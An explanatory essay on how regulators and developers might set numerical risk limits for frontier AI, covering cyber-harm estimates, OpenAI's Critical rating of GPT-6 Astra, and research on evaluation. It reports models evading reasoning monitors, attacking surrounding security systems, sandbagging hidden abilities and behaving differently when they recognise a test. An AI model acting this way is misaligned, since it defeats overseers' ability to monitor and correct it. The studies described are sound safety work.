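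The harm that AI adds is calculated as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one type of fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm is $60 million a year, so AI adds $40 million.

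The calculation then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1. Access for vetted customers counts as less than 1, and publishing the model for anyone to download can count as more than 1, because users can then remove its safeguards.

The paper's baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper then estimates what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The last two rows of the table rescale the result for smaller baselines.

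| Assumption | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| AI defences prevent half the harm from simpler attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences prevent all the harm from simpler attacks | $18.3 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | about $13.6 billion |
| Only losses reported to the FBI in 2024 count ($16.6 billion) | about $2.3 billion |

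Every figure is above $1 billion, the amount Anterola and colleagues take from state law as a reference point. To reduce the $67.9 billion figure to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any company's safeguards achieve it.

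The result is less solid than it looks, because Anterola and colleagues chose the size of AI's effect themselves, as they say. The limit is also very easy to exceed. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, anything that increases it by 0.2% adds $1 billion, and email would exceed that limit. State law applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, whereas most of the paper's total comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only to indicate an order of magnitude.

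They propose a capability threshold that would apply to every company and is not based on these dollar estimates. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The lower confidence bound on the model's success rate would have to be above zero, so that one lucky run could not trigger the requirement. But with the method they name, a single success puts that bound above zero, so one lucky run still could.

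The test is more likely to underestimate a model's ability than to overestimate it. The paper puts the success rate of models that failed all ten attempts at below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. The result also depends on computing power. Models got up to 59% further with ten times as much. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to set the computing budget and the number of attempts in advance.

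Two models passed this test in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires at "High", the level below "Critical". Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements under it.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was "too thin" for a numerical limit. They did not estimate the number of attempts or the harm from each.

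The FBI alone received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, but biological attacks are so rare that there is no comparable record. A biological attacker would also have to succeed at several stages, some of which require knowledge and others physical materials or practical skill. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so if AI doubles the chance at one stage, it doubles the overall chance. But if the practical stages remain very difficult, even the doubled chance could be tiny. Researchers mostly test whether models can supply knowledge, and they have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with the other stages.

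Developers have taken precautions before they were sure that a model had reached a risk threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold for biology in 2025, although it said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to handle a possible disaster, but it does not show how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

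### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

These figures define how bad an event has to be, but not how likely it may be before a developer has to act. Two companies could use the same definition even if one put the chance of such an event at one in ten and the other at one in a million. California penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework, as Anterola and colleagues note, but not one whose framework falls below a common standard. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it promises less in its framework.

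The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to explain and justify how they decide whether each "systemic" risk is acceptable. A developer normally does this by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The developer decides where to set these tiers, but it must allow a safety margin and may not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Code and California's law, but the company still bases its decisions on its own earlier framework.

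Outside assessors have marked developers down for not stating a risk tolerance. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and hardly any company had set a numerical limit on risk. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

### When GPT-6 Astra crossed the line

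In summer 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The extra requirement makes sense because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage during training.

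During one of OpenAI's cyber tests, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was training it at about the same time. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did with software tools.

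OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Before the summer, OpenAI had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. Astra may therefore have reached the Critical level before the matching safeguards were in place, since a company can't know that a model has crossed a threshold until it tests the model.

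The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), citing expert tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It released the model two days later, having concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI published some evidence for that conclusion. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests were deliberately difficult and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the remaining 8.5% does not mean that one attacker in 12 would succeed. But OpenAI didn't state what refusal rate it required.

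OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of cases, so outsiders cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate could still be.

One safeguard had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the release safe overall because the model was also less likely to break security rules. That may be right, but safety then depends more on the model behaving well, because the company is less able to catch bad behaviour.

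OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes raise false alarms and interrupt legitimate work, and it initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this restriction also keeps the functions from some businesses and agencies trying to fix their own security flaws. OpenAI has not published a limit on how often it will wrongly block such users.

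OpenAI also made most of these decisions itself. An internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

### What the British test confirmed

Outside testers have since supported the Critical rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which, unlike The Last Ones, had strong security and no deliberate weak point.

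| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | None | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Unless the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical, succeeds at least 78% of the time, it would have less than about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. A fixed test can become useless as a threshold within months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test network took five months to build and that the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

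The network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found that Astra performed much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems but gives no number, so the rating still involves judgement.

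AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, as its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses. This is the right way to measure ability, and the results support OpenAI's decision to call the models Critical, but they don't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release. By June, Anterola and colleagues had concluded that ordinary public access to the most advanced models was already too risky, even with strong safeguards. OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about a more capable model. To settle the disagreement, someone outside OpenAI would need to measure how often criminals get past the safeguards in practice.

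### Safety cases and the January standards

A company could set out its reasons in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that NHS England already requires for AI scribes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case from a developer's framework, which is a policy for the whole company. A safety case concerns one system, so a developer could use it to explain why it thinks that system's risks are "sufficiently" low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) works through an example covering weapons risks and models that hide their real aims from their developers.

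OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By then OpenAI had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

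OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. The company has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It can also stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is a measurable standard for response speed but not for the chance that a halt will be needed.

The US government is also preparing standards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could use them to check whether a company followed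 its own procedures, but unless the standards also set an acceptable level of risk, each company will continue to choose its own.

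## Which clinical and legal practices could carry over to frontier AI

The people drafting the standards due in January could borrow practices from institutions that already decide how much AI error to accept.

| Case | Error counted | Comparator | Who set the limit | Number | If the system misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR eye screening | Missed disease, false alarms | Fixed figures | Company, advised by the FDA | Rule out 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity | Trial fails |
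| MASAI breast screening | Interval cancers | Two radiologists | Researchers | At most 20% more | Trial fails |
| Skin cancer devices | Missed dangerous lesions | Fixed figure, plus doctors without the device | FDA | 90% sensitivity | Manufacturer must justify a lower figure |
| Sepsis alerts, Mass General Brigham | Missed cases, false alarms | None | Hospital researchers | 80% sensitivity or 15% predictive value | Hospital can move the cut-off |
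| Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor | Missed cases, false alarms | Fixed figures, plus an earlier device | Company and FDA | Lower bounds above 80% | FDA cleared it anyway |
| Legion Health's renewals in Utah | Physicians' disagreements | The clinic's physicians | State and company | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | Company stays at its current stage |
| Fabricated citations | Invented cases and quotations | None | Judges | Zero without a proper check | Fines, disqualification, suspension |
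| Document searches | Missed documents | Keyword searches and human readers | Parties and judge | Often 70–80% recall | Further search |
| AI evidence at trial | Wrong conclusions | Standard for human experts | Judge | None | Exclusion |
| Alaska's probate chatbot | Wrong answers | None | Court administrators | 100% accuracy sought | Delay, narrower scope |
| Garfield.Law | Faulty legal work | None | Regulator of solicitors | None | Discipline, insurance claims |
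| US federal purchasing | Each agency decides | Agency's existing process | Each agency | None | Agency stops using the system |

In most cases where institutions set a numerical limit on errors, the errors are common enough to count within a few years. The worst harms from frontier AI are very rare or still hypothetical, so nobody can set a limit by counting them. Developers can still count other things, such as how often a test misses an ability the model has or how often an expert gets past a safeguard.

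### Measuring what a capability test misses

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do things like break into a network. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. A medical regulator would ask for a diagnostic test's sensitivity, which is the share of patients known to have the disease that the test detects. The equivalent for AI is the share of models known to have the ability that the test detects. A regulator could set a minimum sensitivity, as the FDA did for skin cancer devices.

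*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls such a known model a positive control. According to Kaur, developers routinely build these models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In one of the paper's illustrations, a test draws harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If evaluators start with even odds that a model is dangerous, a clean result lowers the chance to 10%. If the test instead draws harmful behaviour out of 85% of acceptable models, a clean result lowers the chance only to 40%.

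Researchers have already built models of this kind. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train a model that performs well only when the prompt contains a password, so that evaluators without the password see a weak model. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners then ran a blind exercise (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities ("sandbagging"), and another team tried to identify those two. The second team at first caught one of them and wrongly flagged all three normal models. Even after retraining the models, it classified only two of the five correctly.

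Retraining on a single correct demonstration of the task still brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. This matters more than the poor score because a developer choosing safeguards needs to know what a model can do, whether or not it was sandbagging.

Five models are far too few to measure a detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 90% of capable models, evaluators would need to catch all of 29 independent positive controls. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, come closer to a proper diagnostic study. They told models to behave with unusual caution on part of a safety benchmark, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of these models with a false-positive rate of 10%, which they describe as a policy choice. At those rates,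 if one model in 20 were sandbagging, only about 30% of flagged models would be sandbagging.

All these studies rely on artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues concede that a model could be easier or harder to catch if it learned to hide its abilities without anyone training it to. A test that misses many positive controls is clearly inadequate, but even one that catches them all could miss a real case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. Publishing each test's miss rate would at least show how far the tests are from being able to do so.

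### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test, whereas a mole looks the same whether or not it is part of a trial. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from developers' publications. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised an evaluation in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, the model behaved covertly more often, which suggests that recognising the test had made it look safer.

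Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a model that recognises when it is being tested can meet a limit during testing but exceed it in deployment. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the 5% test rate more precise.

One proposal is to give a model the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, report any difference in the results, and narrow the safety claim to match. This seems a sensible condition for any pass mark, though some tasks have no realistic version.

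The size of the effect is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of other hazardous episodes. But the paper found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that it was supposed to carry out a dangerous instruction as part of the test, and did so. Episodes in which a model suspects a test may also be more obviously dangerous, which would make it more likely to refuse anyway.

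### Fixing the pass mark in advance

The pass mark was set and the software locked before the IDx-DR trial began. Kaur similarly wants AI developers to register the harms they will test for, the rates they aim to detect and their decision rule before they test. They would also need to report the exact numerator and denominator for each harm rate. Kaur found only one harm rate reported this way in nine public documents from frontier developers.

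The pass mark can come from the costs of each error, as it does for a biopsy. Let L be how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies those odds by no more than:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than withholding an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, the tests must cut the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of 100 to justify release. Kaur calculates that this would take 92,097 trials without a failure if a dangerous model would fail once in 10,000 trials and an acceptable one half as often.

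Fixed tests go out of date quickly, as the UK institute's hardest cyber range did, and evaluators need freedom to follow up on unexpected results. A developer could therefore allow unplanned tests but use their results only as grounds for rejecting a model, not for approving it.

### How many clean trials would it take?

The rule of three works well for errors about as common as those measured in clinical settings. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians checked 600 random conversations with a mental-health chatbot for cases where a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and received no crisis resources. With no such case among the 600, the rate could still be as high as 0.5% of conversations. Developers of widely used models need to rule out much lower rates. The table shows how many independent trials without a failure would rule out each rate at 95% confidence. Kaur's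 figures stop at one in 100,000, and the last row uses the same formula.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 2,996,000 | 1,000 |

A large company could afford three million prompts, but they would not be fully independent, because test writers usually produce many variations on each idea. With 25 variations per idea and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, each prompt provides less than a third as much information as an independent one, so the developer would need about 10 million. If the grader misses a tenth of harmful answers, the developer would need about a million more. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out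 that even one failure in a billion may be too many if a billion people keep agents running all the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of trials. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and divides each harmful answer's weight by how many times likelier the change made it. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the change made each of them 1,000 times likelier, the estimated rate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

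It works only if the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, and an outside auditor would need access to the model's internals. It also estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then use the riskiest prompts to extrapolate how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They assume that the logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time, the method predicts about 5% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst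 of 100,000.

In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test prompts resemble real ones and that attackers do not adapt. Both methods also estimate only how often a model gives a harmful answer. Testing more prompts cannot show how often such an answer leads to a death.

### A comparator that does not drift

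MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists over the same period. A frontier developer that measures marginal risk against its competitors' models has no such stable comparator. SaferAI's assessment of 12 companies' policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), warns that this practice could weaken standards across the industry. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61%.

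A safety benchmark can compare AI systems without showing whether their risk is acceptable. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry group MLCommons, sets its grades relative to the best AI systems available. The grades help a buyer choose between products, but a system with the top grade may still pose an unacceptable risk.

A fixed baseline avoids this drift but could keep a useful model from defenders. Developers could therefore report a model's risk relative to both a fixed year and today's models. Someone would still have to limit the total risk, which no single developer controls. Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit, partly because companies now feel pressure to match the competitor with the weakest rules.

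### Numerical gates for wider access

Legion Health's software must reach a stated agreement rate before physicians stop checking its renewals in advance. OpenAI already reviews its models between stages, but it has not published a numerical threshold for passing these reviews. A developer might set one by requiring that outside experts fail in all 299 independent attempts to get past a safeguard before vetted customers get access. That result would show a success rate below 1% for experts of similar skill.

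Gates limit how many people can use a model while evidence comes in, and the developer can close them again. They work less well for catching rare misuse. If one customer in 10,000 would attempt something catastrophic, a pilot with 1,000 customers has less than a 10% chance of including even one. Vetting customers makes the pilot a weaker test, because it removes the people the developer most needs to learn about. A developer that publishes a model for download also cannot move anyone back to an earlier stage.

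The measure used to decide whether to deploy a system also has to predict the harm, and Utah's agreement rates may not do that. Counting safeguard failures makes sense only if real attackers use methods similar to those used in testing.

### Who answers for a catastrophe

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations, and when a federal agency uses high-impact AI, a named official signs off on the risk. Frontier AI developers are less clear about who is responsible. In SaferAI's assessment, the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's position in detail.

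An executive could certify that the company ran the planned tests, that the results met a stated limit, and that the report lists every known gap. A signature is most useful when the signer can check what it covers, and no executive can verify that a model will never help cause a disaster. If one of the certified statements was false, a regulator could punish the company before anyone was hurt.

Punishing fabricated citations after the harm works because the harm is usually small and the court can correct it. Lawyers and judges have also learned from each case. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to improve gradually after accidents, as older industries did.

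A company's assets also limit how much liability can deter it. If the harm is H, the probability is p and the company can pay at most W, its expected loss is:

p × min(H, W)

Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company has $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it has. A company that considered only money would therefore refuse to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth ten times its price to society. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay for damage, but insurers' funds are limited too. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is too small to change this calculation.

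Liability can still deter developers from causing harms whose damages they can pay, such as fraud that a company knew its model made easy. For catastrophes, governments need rules that apply before developers release a model.

### Restricting what nobody can measure

Garfield.Law cannot propose case law, and Alaska's chatbot answers only questions about probate. A frontier developer could likewise withhold some functions, such as detailed help with dangerous viruses, until it has good evidence that its safeguards work. Withholding functions suits biology best, because Anterola and colleagues could not find enough data in that field to set a numerical limit.

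Restricting which requests a model will answer would shut out many legitimate users, because a scientist developing a vaccine may need the same information as a terrorist. A general model also has to detect which requests are prohibited, so it will miss some and wrongly refuse others. Developers can partly avoid these errors by leaving out a function, for example by not connecting a model to laboratory equipment, which is easier to inspect than an instruction to refuse.

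### Where the comparison breaks down

Medicine has no experience with a single error that kills a million people. The expected death toll leaves out most of what matters about such an error. A one in a million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death, but a society can be confident of recovering only from the single death.

Unlike diseases, attackers also study a screening test to learn how to avoid it, so a failure rate measured before release may not last. An attacker whose prompt works once in 10,000 tries on average has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when they asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they asked each one 10,000 times. Attackers can also share a method that works, which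 raises everyone's success rate at once.

Copies of a model can also fail together because they share a fault. If 1,000 hospitals each have a doctor with a 1% chance of developing a dangerous habit in a given year, about ten hospitals will have the problem. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of developing the same fault, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has the problem at once. Limits for individual doctors or devices don't account for this risk.

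The FDA authorises a device for a stated use and group of patients, so testers know whom to recruit. A general model has no fixed intended use. Ziosi and colleagues note that its abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Tests can support a claim such as "experts with these tools failed to break into this network", but there is no clear set of uses over which to measure whether the model is safe in general.

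### Should governments license frontier AI like a medicine?

The idea of an FDA for AI dates to at least 2017. Its main attraction, according to AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, is that companies would have to examine their systems for harm before release. Carpenter (2024) was more cautious about copying drug approval, because a regulator would have trouble defining the product and estimating harms with no track record, and because the risks might spread from one system or user to others.

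In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, though some officials wanted early access without the power to block a release (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. The White House later appeared to back away from this, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), which accepts the concerns about cyber attacks but opposes approval before release.

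The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks rather than requiring it to be proven safe. It authorised IDx-DR knowing that the software missed about one case in eight, because it judged the benefits greater than the risks. A licence for frontier AI could similarly require good evidence on stated risks. But officials would first need to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no government has yet done.

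Another obstacle is that the executive branch has no clear legal authority to impose vetting. Former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed this problem and a voluntary alternative in an interview with Lawfare. In July the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that a licensing agency would come to serve established companies and punish politically unpopular ones. It notes that an executive order set up a supposedly voluntary evaluation process, yet the White House intervened when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models. This is a serious objection, though the example also shows that officials can pressure a company without a licensing law. A published limit would make it easier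 to see when a decision was arbitrary.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted in July that the administration and the industry might settle on something like FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts and update tests faster than a government agency, but the companies it supervised might have too much influence over the limits it set. In October, Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was calling for an approval system.

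### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A regulator can use a risk threshold without precise risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

Suppose the limit is an added risk of one in 10,000 per year that a biological attack kills at least 1,000 people, and that five groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. AI could then raise each group's chance to at most three in 100,000, since 5 × (3 − 1) / 100,000 is one in 10,000. The capability threshold would be the level of help that triples a group's chance of success. If a model without safeguards would add ten times the permitted risk, its safeguards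 would have to prevent at least 90% of that added risk.

These inputs are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, can also show that a company is much stricter about one danger than another. But companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate, and having regulators check the results.

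Some consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit on AI risk, but other industries don't provide a single figure for them to copy. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The strictest of these limits is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, so a government that copied one would still have to explain why that level of safety was right for AI.
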